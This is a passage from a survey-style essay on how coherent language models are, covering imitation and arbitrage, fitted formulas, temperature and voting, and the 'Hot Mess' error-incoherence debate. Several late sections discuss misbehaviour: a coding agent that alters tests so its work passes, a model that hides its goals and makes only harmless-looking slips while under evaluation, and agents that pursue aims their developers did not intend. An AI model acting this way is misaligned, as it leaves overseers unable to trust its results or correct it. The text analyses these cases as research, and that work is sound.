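Dragonevskiy (2026) argues in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that even a perfect imitator of human text would be incoherent. Language models first learn by predicting the next word, and the best possible predictor matches how often each continuation follows a given text. If groups of writers differ in both beliefs and style, the predictor's answer should depend on the style of the question.

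Suppose half of all writers believe that a herb prevents colds and half deny it. Believers write formally 80% of the time, and deniers write informally 80% of the time, so a formal text has an 80% chance of coming from a believer. A model that imitates these writers perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.80 when the question is formal and 0.20 when it is informal. A trader can pay the model $0.20 for a ticket worth $1 if the herb works, sell it an identical ticket for $0.80, and keep $0.60 either way. (By Andrews and Sarkar's measure the profit is 0.30, because the trader uses two tickets.) More data would not help, since it would only make the imitation more exact.

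This result requires the writers who disagree to also write in different styles. If both groups wrote in the same style, the imitator would give 0.50 every time. Within each style, the imitator is coherent, giving the denial 0.20 when it gives the claim 0.80. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself on stock questions with nearly identical wording. Dragonevskiy attributes such failures to other causes, including difficulty with negation.

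The imitator has arguably made no mistake, because style is evidence about who wrote a text and 0.80 is the correct probability that a formal writer will endorse the herb. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but replies that a user's style is not evidence about whether the herb works, yet the user takes 0.80 as the probability that it does. The theorem applies to a pure imitator, however, and developers train commercial models further, so it does not show how much of the effect remains in those models.

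Dragonevskiy also tested four small models, in work that has had no outside peer review. Within a single question format, the median sure profit was at most 0.024, below the 0.05 threshold he had set in advance for continuing the project. He then compared answers to Russian yes-or-no questions with answers to English true-or-false questions and found average profits of 0.02 to 0.15. This fits the theorem, but he chose the comparison after seeing the first results, and a model may know less in one language than in the other.

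Ignorance explains the detailed results better than imitation of groups that disagree. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. But when it was asked which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer, the median profit was 0.43 to 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair of answers. Writers rarely disagree about the heights of mountains, so the model was probably guessing with great confidence.

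## Whether a model can be more consistent than the people it learned from

Dragonevskiy's perfect imitator contradicts itself because it copies people who disagree. But copying people can also remove inconsistency. Decades before language models, psychologists found that a formula fitted to a person's judgments often predicts outcomes better than the person does.

### Formulas fitted to judges

Suppose an admissions officer scores 200 applicants after looking at their grades and test results. A statistician then finds the weights for grades and tests that best reproduce her scores, without knowing how the applicants later performed. The resulting formula gives the same score to applicants with the same grades and test results, and its rankings are transitive because it reduces every applicant to one number.

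In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with formulas fitted to their own ratings. Each psychologist had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. All the patients had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and Goldberg measured accuracy by the correlation with these diagnoses. It averaged 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas, and 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. Even when Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they did better than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

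The improvement is small because a formula discards some good judgment along with the noise. Goldberg uses an equation that separates the two:

judge's accuracy = *R* × formula's accuracy + *C* × √(1 − *E*²) × √(1 − *R*²)

*R* is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the formula's. *E* is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores. *C* measures how well the psychologist's departures from the formula match the part of the diagnoses that the best weighted sum misses. On average *R* was 0.77, *E* was 0.46 and *C* was 0.08, so the first term is about 0.24 and the second about 0.05. Replacing a psychologist with a formula raises the first term to 0.31 but removes the second.

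If the departures contain enough insight, the formula does worse than the judge. This happened in a group of 181 patients for whom *C* averaged 0.19. The psychologists' accuracy for these patients was 0.20, and the formulas' was 0.13.

Averaging several judges' ratings also removes noise. When Goldberg averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, accuracy rose to 0.35, higher than the typical formula's. A formula fitted to these averages was less accurate, at 0.33, presumably because little noise was left to remove.

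Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compares Goldberg's result with four others. The figures are average correlations with the true outcome:

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
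| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The fitted formulas beat the judges in every row, by 0.03 to 0.17. They did so even in the last row, where the true values came from multiplying features of the ellipses together, so no weighted sum could reproduce them exactly.

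The last two columns don't use the judges' weights. For the random weights, Dawes and a colleague drew the size of each weight at random 10,000 times. They fixed only its direction, so that better test scores always counted in a student's favor. The fitted formulas clearly beat random weights only with the ellipses, but they should have done so elsewhere too if they worked by preserving a judge's expertise. Applying the same rule every time evidently mattered more than the judge's particular weights.

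Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining the information. In a study he describes, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did.

Dawes knew of one published exception, in which people predicted better than the formulas fitted to their judgments. Bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and were right about 74% of them, compared with 72% for the formulas. The result depended on how the researcher entered the financial ratios, some of which had a few extreme values. In a reanalysis that corrected for this, 72% of the formulas beat their loan officers. Simply comparing each firm's assets with its liabilities gave the right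 answer for 80% of the firms.

A fitted formula cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. If the admissions officer always gives too much credit for a famous school, her formula will too. Goldberg quotes a warning that the same applies to a group whose members share a misconception.

### Temperature and majority votes

A language model can remove variation in a similar way. Suppose 60% of the people whose text it learned from would give one answer to a question and 40% another. A model that copied them perfectly would give the two answers in the same proportions. Lowering the temperature, *T*, makes the more common answer more likely, because the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1.

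| Temperature | Commoner answer | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 97% |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as asking two people at random and keeping their answer only if they agree. If 60% of people give the more common answer and 40% give the other, two people agree on the more common answer 36% of the time and on the other 16% of the time. The more common answer therefore makes up 69% of the answers kept (36 out of 52). A temperature of 0.1 has the same effect as requiring ten people to agree.

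If the model's more common answer is right, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises accuracy from 60% to 98%. If that answer is wrong, accuracy falls from 40% to 2%. The model becomes equally consistent in both cases, so a researcher who measures only how often its answers agree cannot tell whether accuracy rose or fell.

At a temperature near 0, the model in effect gives the most common answer among the people it learned from, as a vote would. A majority vote can be much more accurate than a single judge. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

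This calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose that half the questions are easy, with 90% of people getting them right, and half are tricky, with only 30% getting them right. Each judge is still right 60% of the time. A majority of three is right on 97.2% of the easy questions but only 21.6% of the tricky ones, for an average of 59.4%, slightly worse than a single judge. The majority of a very large crowd gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every tricky one wrong, so its average is about 50%.

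The comparison with voting is also imperfect because a language model chooses one token at a time. Suppose 40% of people answer "Paris", 30% "New York" and 30% "New Delhi". If each token is a whole word, a model that learned from these answers starts with "New" at a temperature of 0, because 60% of the answers begin that way. It therefore never gives the most common answer, "Paris".

A model that always gives the same answer to the same question can still be incoherent. Suppose Dragonevskiy's imitator is asked a yes-or-no question about the herb in each style, and it says yes 80% of the time in one style and 20% in the other. The two answers conflict 68% of the time, and at a temperature of 0 they always conflict. Lowering the temperature can also make a model incoherent even if the people it learned from are coherent. It favors the most common answers, and majority preferences can form a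 cycle even when each person's preferences are transitive.

### Chess models that outplayed their sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could use this mechanism to outperform everyone it had learned from. They first proved that a model that copies these people perfectly cannot do so at a temperature of 1 if everyone contributes equally to the data on every question. Its score is then the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best one.

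A low temperature removes this limit if the most common answer is right often enough. Suppose a chemist and a historian answer questions with four options, half on chemistry and half on history. Each knows their own subject perfectly and guesses in the other, so each scores 62.5%. A model that imitates both equally gives the right answer to a question in either subject 62.5% of the time and each wrong answer 12.5% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it always gives the right answer.

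Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games from Lichess, a free chess website. They trained small language models on games by players rated below a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned only to continue the written record of a game, one character at a time. They were given no board, no rules and no information about which players were strong. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program set to three different strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

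At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. That is a large improvement over a 1000-rated player, since a 500-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 95% in most rating systems. Neither model passed its ceiling without a low temperature, as the proof predicts. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not pass 1500 at any temperature.

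To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the model with the lowest ceiling and compared the moves it made at a temperature of 0.001 with those it would have made at 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised its average chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%. The gain was small in most positions, but more than 5 percentage points in some. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves but sometimes blunder badly. If they blunder in different ways, a sensible move is still the most common.

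They suggest that the third model failed because its data had too little variety. They measured variety by calculating how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. Choices were less evenly spread in data with a higher rating ceiling. They think a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player.

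The evidence for this explanation is limited. The measure covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once in the data. Raising the ceiling changed both the players' skill and their variety, so a better test would compare players of equal skill who vary by different amounts. The other two models also stopped improving at about 1500, which may be as well as a small model can play without seeing the board.

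Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to reading comprehension questions. But Zhang and colleagues compared each model with itself at other temperatures, so these results do not show that any model surpassed the people who wrote its training text. They also caution that removing errors, as the chess model did, is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the ability of human experts.

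### Selecting and combining knowledge

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish removing noise from two other ways a model can outperform its sources: relying on whoever knows the subject, and combining facts when no single person knows them all. To study each separately, they invented a world of fictional people and places, then trained language models on texts about it written by simulated experts, each with some true beliefs and some false ones.

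In the experiment on noise, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. The most common answer can be right even when most experts are wrong, because the wrong experts give different answers. If 20 experts give the right name and the other 80 are spread over 40 wrong names, each wrong name gets about two votes. If there were only two possible answers, all 80 would give the same wrong one, and it would be the most common.

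Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, so a vote may give the wrong answer. A model can still learn the truth if the people who know a subject write more about it. Suppose 1,000 people believe a myth about the law and 50 lawyers know better. If each lawyer writes 100 texts about it and everyone else writes one, the truth appears in 5,000 texts and the myth in 1,000. A model can also learn a falsehood this way, for example if the people who believe a conspiracy theory write about it most. In the experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate, and its accuracy was higher when the experts kept more closely to what they knew.

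Combining facts was much harder. If one expert knows only which company a woman works for, and another knows only where that company is based, neither can say where her employer is based. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. It then correctly answered 34% of the questions that no expert could answer. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common place, would have got 20%.

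This experiment also shows a kind of incoherence. The model answered nearly all questions about single facts correctly, so most of its wrong answers to two-step questions conflicted with the answers it would give if asked about each step separately. When it could write down the intermediate step, such as the name of the company, its accuracy rose above 60%. Reasoning in text can therefore make a model's answers more consistent without giving it any new facts.

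Their classification does not cover discovering something none of the sources knew, as a game program can when it learns by playing against itself.

### Training that rewards coherence

Developers could also train for coherence directly. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes measuring how incoherent a model's answers are and adding the result as a penalty during training. This would require no human ratings or correct answers, because a program can generate the questions and calculate the penalty from the model's answers alone. He describes three penalties:

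- For probabilities, the penalty is the largest sure profit, the measure that Andrews and Sarkar used.
- For purchases, it is 1 minus the efficiency index.
- For bets on uncertain events, it measures how far the model's choices depart from maximizing expected utility with a single set of beliefs and a single utility function for money.

The last penalty can detect problems that the purchase test misses. Suppose a woman can buy tickets that pay $10 if it rains and tickets that pay $10 if it stays dry. At first she has $5, rain tickets cost $2 and dry tickets cost $1, and she buys two rain tickets and one dry one. Later she has $30, both kinds cost $1, and she buys 10 rain tickets and 20 dry ones. Her purchases pass the test for a single ranking of baskets because she couldn't have afforded the second basket the first time.

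But if an extra dollar never becomes worth more to her as she gets richer, the first purchase makes sense only if she thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. The second makes sense only if she thinks dry weather is at least as likely as rain, so no beliefs about the weather can justify both purchases.

Andrews relies on theorems that work in both directions. If a model's answers to a set of questions have no penalty, then a set of beliefs, a utility function, or both will explain them, so no further test of the same answers could show that they violate that standard. This is a stronger guarantee than passing a few separate consistency checks, but the model could still contradict itself on other questions.

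He does not report training a model this way, but he cites work that suggests training can make a model more coherent. Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and it then did better on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks, even though the reward did not depend on consistency. This result gives some support to the idea that training removes inconsistencies that lower a model's score.

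In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) put coherence into the training data instead. They doubt that the efficiency index is a good target, citing evidence that it depends heavily on how researchers design the test. They simulated 50,000 shoppers who each made 50 purchases of three goods. A program drew each purchase at random and normally kept it only if it was consistent with the shopper's earlier ones, so the data did not favor any particular tastes. Aguiar and Kashaev then used the data to train Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts how quantities change over time.

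They then tested it on 154 real people who had each divided a budget among three investments 50 times. Only 20 were perfectly consistent, and the average efficiency index across all 154 was 0.870. The model used each person's first 35 choices to predict later ones. Training on consistent shoppers reduced its error by 31% for the next choice, and by 17% to 18% on average over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices.

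It isn't clear that the consistency of the simulated shoppers caused this improvement. The original Chronos-2 may never have been trained on data about people spending a fixed budget at changing prices, and it would have learned how that works from any simulated shoppers. Aguiar and Kashaev did not test this by comparing their model with one trained on inconsistent shoppers facing the same kinds of prices. They also don't report whether the model's predictions are consistent. Better predictions are not evidence of greater coherence, because a perfect forecaster of inconsistent people would predict their inconsistencies.

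### What gets removed along with the errors

Variation between people often reflects different preferences rather than error. If 60% of people prefer tea and 40% prefer coffee, a model that has learned these proportions will answer "tea" 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. A company that uses such a model to simulate its customers would conclude that almost none of them want coffee. On questions of fact, the same setting hides minority answers that may be correct.

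A formula or model trained on average behavior can also miss real exceptions. The psychologists' departures from their formulas contained some accurate information, and removing it made predictions worse for one group of patients. Over ten choices, training on consistent shoppers improved predictions for 121 of the 154 people and made them worse for 33. Predictions tended to be better for more consistent people, so the training may have suppressed some real habits of people who don't fit the theory. Chance could also explain some of the 33 worse results.

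Penalizing a model for incoherence might make it lose knowledge. For example, if there are four possible outcomes, the model can avoid any sure loss by giving each a probability of 0.25, whatever it knows about them. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy all his conditions and still have terrible beliefs or goals, so he proposes the penalties only as a supplement to other training.

Some choices that the penalties discourage are reasonable. The woman who bought weather tickets may expect dry weather but need a taxi home if it rains, so her first few dollars matter more if it rains. The standard theory behind the third penalty assumes that money is equally useful whether or not it rains. It also excludes ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Someone may prefer betting on a box with 50 red and 50 black balls to betting on one with an unknown mixture, whichever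 color wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second box fits the person's preferences for both colors, but avoiding unknown odds could be sensible for a machine that knows little about its situation. Andrews points out that other versions of the theory allow for ambiguity aversion and for money mattering more in some situations, and a developer could base the penalty on one of those.

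A developer must also decide which answers should agree. Andrews would hold the model's role fixed within each test, because a model that advises a retiree and a young investor has good reason to recommend different portfolios. But he would penalize the model for answering differently when only the wording changes. That penalty would remove many of the failures described earlier, though it could also teach a model to ignore hints in the wording, such as a doctor's choice to mention the survival rate instead of the death rate.

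The penalty could also remove preferential gaps. If an agent has a gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album and answers each question in a separate conversation, it can't remember which option it has turned down. Its choices may then look like a contradiction that leaves it worse off, and training would push it to rank one option above the other. A developer who wanted to use such gaps for safe shutdown, as Thornley proposes, would have to exclude those choices from the penalty.

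## How consistent agents are over repeated runs and long tasks

Lowering the temperature or voting among several answers can make a model's response to a short question more consistent, but these methods help less when an agent works on a task for hours. Such an agent may run commands and act on the results hundreds of times, so a small difference early on can send two runs in different directions. When the agent fails, it may fail the same way every time or differently each time. Some researchers think this pattern indicates whether very capable systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by making varied errors that resemble industrial accidents.

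### Constant and varying error

Suppose two surveyors each measure a 100-meter bridge twice. The first gets 108 and 112 meters. Her average is 10 meters too long, and each measurement is 2 meters from that average. Squaring these distances gives a constant error of 100 and a varying error of 4. They add up to 104, which is the average of her squared errors, 8² and 12². The second surveyor gets 90 and 110 meters. His average is exactly right, so his average squared error of 100 comes entirely from variation.

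Statisticians call the constant part of the error squared bias and the varying part variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 4% for the first surveyor and 100% for the second, though their total errors are almost equal.

This share can rise while both parts fall:

| Agent | Constant error | Varying error | Total error | Error-incoherence |
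|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Later version | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

The later version has a quarter of the error and varies less, but variation accounts for a larger share of its remaining error. Error-incoherence is also different from incoherent preferences or probabilities. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question has an error-incoherence of 0, even if that answer contradicts all its other answers.

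For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues ran automatic tests on each program an agent wrote. If the agent passes a test in a fraction *p* of its runs, its constant error is (1 − *p*)², its varying error is *p*(1 − *p*), and the total is 1 − *p*. Error-incoherence, the varying share of the total, is therefore *p*, so an agent that passes the test 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 90%. Over many equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the chance that an agent that has failed a test would pass it on a fresh run.

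### Longer reasoning and more actions

Hägele and colleagues tested three commercial reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open-weight Qwen3 family. They gave the models three main kinds of task:

- multiple-choice exams, namely GPQA, which covers advanced science, and MMLU
- SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour for each
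- questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected, with the safe answer treated as correct

Each question received at least 30 answers. On the exams, each question was run three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples placed before it, so some of the variation came from the examples and not from random sampling.

Hägele and colleagues then sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned, and the software problems by how many actions they took. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and kind of task. They call this their most robust finding, though the size of the rise varied. On the software problems, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly.

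Models reason longer about harder questions, so the result might only show that hard questions produce scattered errors. That would still be informative, because a hard question could instead lead a model to the same wrong answer every time. Accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning, but lower accuracy alone would tend to reduce error-incoherence, which on a single test equals the pass rate.

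Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend, though Hägele and colleagues assume there are none. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 questions out of 100, and a model always gives the true answer except for random slips. If it slips 1% of the time on easy questions, most of its apparent errors are consistent ones on the two questions where the key is wrong, and its error-incoherence is about a third. If it slips 30% of the time on hard questions, its error-incoherence is about 95%.

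The researchers also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question to hold difficulty constant. The longer runs were about as accurate but had much higher error-incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this may reflect the questions rather than the models. Short plausible arguments might exist for only one or two of the possible answers, while longer arguments could support more. A run might also become long because the model was already unsure. In either case, long reasoning would indicate that another run might give a different answer, but it would not cause the difference.

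The results of an experiment with reasoning budgets, the settings that control how much a model reasons, fit this interpretation. Larger budgets made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning by itself made answers vary more, larger budgets should have tended to increase error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives a model more opportunity to go back and correct itself, which could outweigh any effect of length.

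Averaging answers reduced variation much more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged its stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. The varying error was inversely proportional to group size, while the constant error stayed the same. For the later agent in the table, averaging ten runs would cut the varying error from 0.06 to 0.006 and leave the constant error at 0.04, so error-incoherence would fall from 60% to 13%. But an agent cannot use averaging to correct an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

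### Larger models and harder questions

Hägele and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, grouping the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Constant error fell at a similar rate in every group, but varying error fell more slowly on the hard questions.

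Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise on the hardest questions. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, points out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell as model size increased in four of the five groups, and objects that the Hot Mess paper's abstract emphasizes the exceptions.

A more basic objection is that the measure tends to rise as models become more accurate. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran the published code on invented answers. A model that is right 8 times out of 9 gets the maximum score of 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 and is otherwise right gets 0.125. They show that, when each answer is a single letter, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common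 one, divided by the number of wrong answers. For example, suppose two models answer two questions ten times each:

| Result | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| First question | Same wrong answer 10 times | Right 9 times |
| Second question | Right 7 times | Right 9 times |
| Answers that differ from the most common one | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong answers | 13 | 2 |
| Error-incoherence | About 23% | About 100% |

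The stronger model is better in every ordinary sense, including consistency, yet its score is more than four times as high.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families. The same was true on GPQA. These results are compatible with the original ones. Larger models contradict themselves less, even on hard questions, but in some families a larger share of their remaining error on those questions is scattered. A user who wants to know whether a model will give the same answer tomorrow needs to know how often it contradicts itself, rather than what share of its error is scattered.

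Hägele and colleagues found a clearer effect of model size in an artificial task. They trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. The constant error was the distance from the average endpoint to the lowest point, and the varying error was the spread of the endpoints. As the models got larger, the constant error fell much faster than the varying error. They conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

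This experiment differs from the others because the spread in its results came from different starting points, not from repeated runs. The models ran at a temperature of 0, so a model would take the same path every time from the same starting point. RobertM adds that the smaller models missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were inclined to aim elsewhere. The largest model in the experiment had only about 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), less than a thousandth of the largest Qwen3 model's 32 billion.

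### How people rate coherence

The study grew out of a survey by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of its co-authors. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he calls the hot mess theory. To test it, he asked researchers he knew to list machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 in all. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis.

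One group rated the intelligence of living creatures, organizations and machine learning models, and another group rated their coherence. Within each category, the more intelligent entries tended to be rated less coherent. The raters also judged machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

These rankings are evidence of how people perceive coherence, which may differ from how consistently the entities act. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that people may not understand what intelligent creatures are doing. A crow, for example, might be as coherent as a sea anemone but have purposes that are harder to recognize.

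The question combined three ideas: how well a single fixed utility function explained an entity's behavior, how well the behavior fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Shah argues that any behavior can be explained by some utility function, so the raters were probably judging whether a simple one could explain it. A person who wants friends, a career and time to learn the cello has more complicated goals than a sea anemone, but she does not necessarily undermine herself.

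Even if intelligence reduces coherence, it could still make an agent more effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the fraction falls from 0.9 to 0.5, effectiveness rises from 9 to 50. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub would rather ask how much influence a system has on its environment, since a very influential system could be dangerous without being perfectly coherent.

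### Scattered errors and scattered goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to fail inconsistently than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. RobertM objects by imagining a model with a varying error of one in a thousand and a constant error of one in a million. Its error-incoherence would be 99.9%, but he argues that this gives no reason to infer that the model lacks consistent goals contrary to people's interests. One of the paper's authors replied to his post that this would still be a much better position, because any unintended goal would probably differ between runs and over time.

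That reply assumes that inconsistent errors come from inconsistent goals, which is not always true. A burglar who tries a different window every night fails in a different way each time but always wants to get in. Consistent errors don't imply a wrong goal either. A child who has never learned to carry digits makes the same mistake in every sum that requires carrying, however much she wants the right answer.

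A model that concealed its goals would be especially hard to detect this way. The author argued that such a model would show constant error, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. But it might have no reason to act on a hidden goal during a science exam. It would then make only ordinary slips, and its errors would look scattered and harmless while researchers were measuring them.

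Another participant in the discussion defended the study's relevance, arguing that a system that was very good at pursuing its goal but had learned the wrong one should fail consistently, so scattered failures count somewhat against that possibility. The same participant called this evidence extremely weak, which seems fair for models that nobody had shown to have such a goal. There is also evidence in the other direction. METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, reported in August 2026 that many agents had sustained a common aim their developers did not intend.

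The authors conceded that calling their measure "coherence" had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They have since revised their summary to clarify that the measure concerns only the makeup of a model's errors, not how many it makes or how consistent its successful runs are.

The measure also requires a known right answer, because constant error is the distance from that answer. When Hägele and colleagues let models answer the questions about attitudes in their own words, they could measure only how much the answers varied. The same problem would arise with most advice and with any long project that people could reasonably finish in different ways.

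Even a clear target may be the wrong one. Suppose developers reward a coding agent for passing tests, and it learns to alter the tests. Its test results then show no errors, even though it fails the developers' real purpose in the same way every time. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect that such constant error could come to dominate as models improve, because better training toward a badly chosen target removes the other errors but not this one.

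### Newer models

Hägele and colleagues tested models that were among the most advanced in summer 2025, but developers have since replaced them. Graham and colleagues tested 16 commercial models, including the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They counted how often a model contradicts itself when asked the same question again, but did not measure error-incoherence.

They argue that many earlier tests mistake ambiguity or indifference for incoherence. For example, they cite a study that gave GPT-4o comparisons like those Mazeika and colleagues used to infer its preferences between nationalities. GPT-4o chose a neutral option every time it was offered one. Ambiguity or indifference might also explain why Claude Sonnet 4, when asked about being disconnected, switched between the two permitted answers on almost every run. Hägele and colleagues chose that example because its variation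 was among the highest in their data.

Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether someone who has had four beers can drive home. They asked each one 20 times and let the models answer freely. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the 20 answers into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The score is the effective number of positions,

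exp(−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ),

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. For example, a split of 19 to 1 between two positions scores 1.22.

The commercial models averaged 1.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. This is evidence that newer models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions. However, the study did not test long tasks, and most of the models answered with reasoning turned off. Graham and colleagues admit that their idea of a clear answer largely matches what developers train models to say, which could favor the commercial models.

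Narrow additional training had a large effect on consistency. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on code with hidden security flaws averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. The altered model also got worse at arithmetic, so lost ability may explain some of its contradictions, but other altered models became less consistent without such a loss. In two cases, adding an equal amount of ordinary training data kept the model about as consistent as the original. Training can therefore add or remove contradictions, depending on what the examples cover.

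### Success on long tasks

Success rates are more direct evidence of reliability on work that takes hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. The task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours, but for an 80% success rate it drops to about 3 hours. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

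The gap between 3 and 16 hours does not show how much the agent varies from run to run. An agent that succeeds on half of all 16-hour tasks might always succeed on the same half and always fail on the rest, in which case running it again would never help. Or it might have an even chance on every task, in which case a second run would succeed on half of the tasks the first run failed. If each task counts as a single pass or fail, error-incoherence is 0 in the first case and 50% in the second, though the success rate is the same.

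A rough calculation suggests that an agent's success depends on more than the length of the task. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every hour of every task, and succeeded on half of the 16-hour tasks, it would succeed on 80% of tasks lasting about 5 hours. In fact, it reaches 80% only on tasks lasting about 3 hours, so it fails more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. One likely reason is that some short tasks are unusually hard for it. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, researchers would need to publish the results of many runs on each task.

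People's reliability on such tasks is harder to measure. METR's task lengths measure how long skilled people take, not how often the same person would succeed on repeated attempts. The software developers who gave different estimates for the same task on two days show that professionals vary too. But the difference between two estimates doesn't measure constant error, because both can be far too low even when they are close together. A person who has spent 16 hours on a problem will also remember the solution, so a fair comparison with an agent that starts afresh would need new tasks of equal difficulty.

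## What beating people at games shows

Researchers rarely have people do the same long tasks they give to agents, so comparisons on those tasks are rough. Games allow a direct comparison, because both sides follow the same rules and the result is clear. Programs have been stronger than the best people at chess and Go for years. But a player can win because it plays well or because its opponent plays badly.

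### What a rating measures

Chess players and chess programs have ratings, which predict how one will score against another. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If a player's rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's, the formula predicts an average score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a 400-point lead gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If there are no draws, that means ten wins for every loss. An 800-point lead gives about 0.99, or a hundred wins for every loss. Only rating differences matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. The formula is a random utility model in which a player's strength is the fixed value and luck is the noise.

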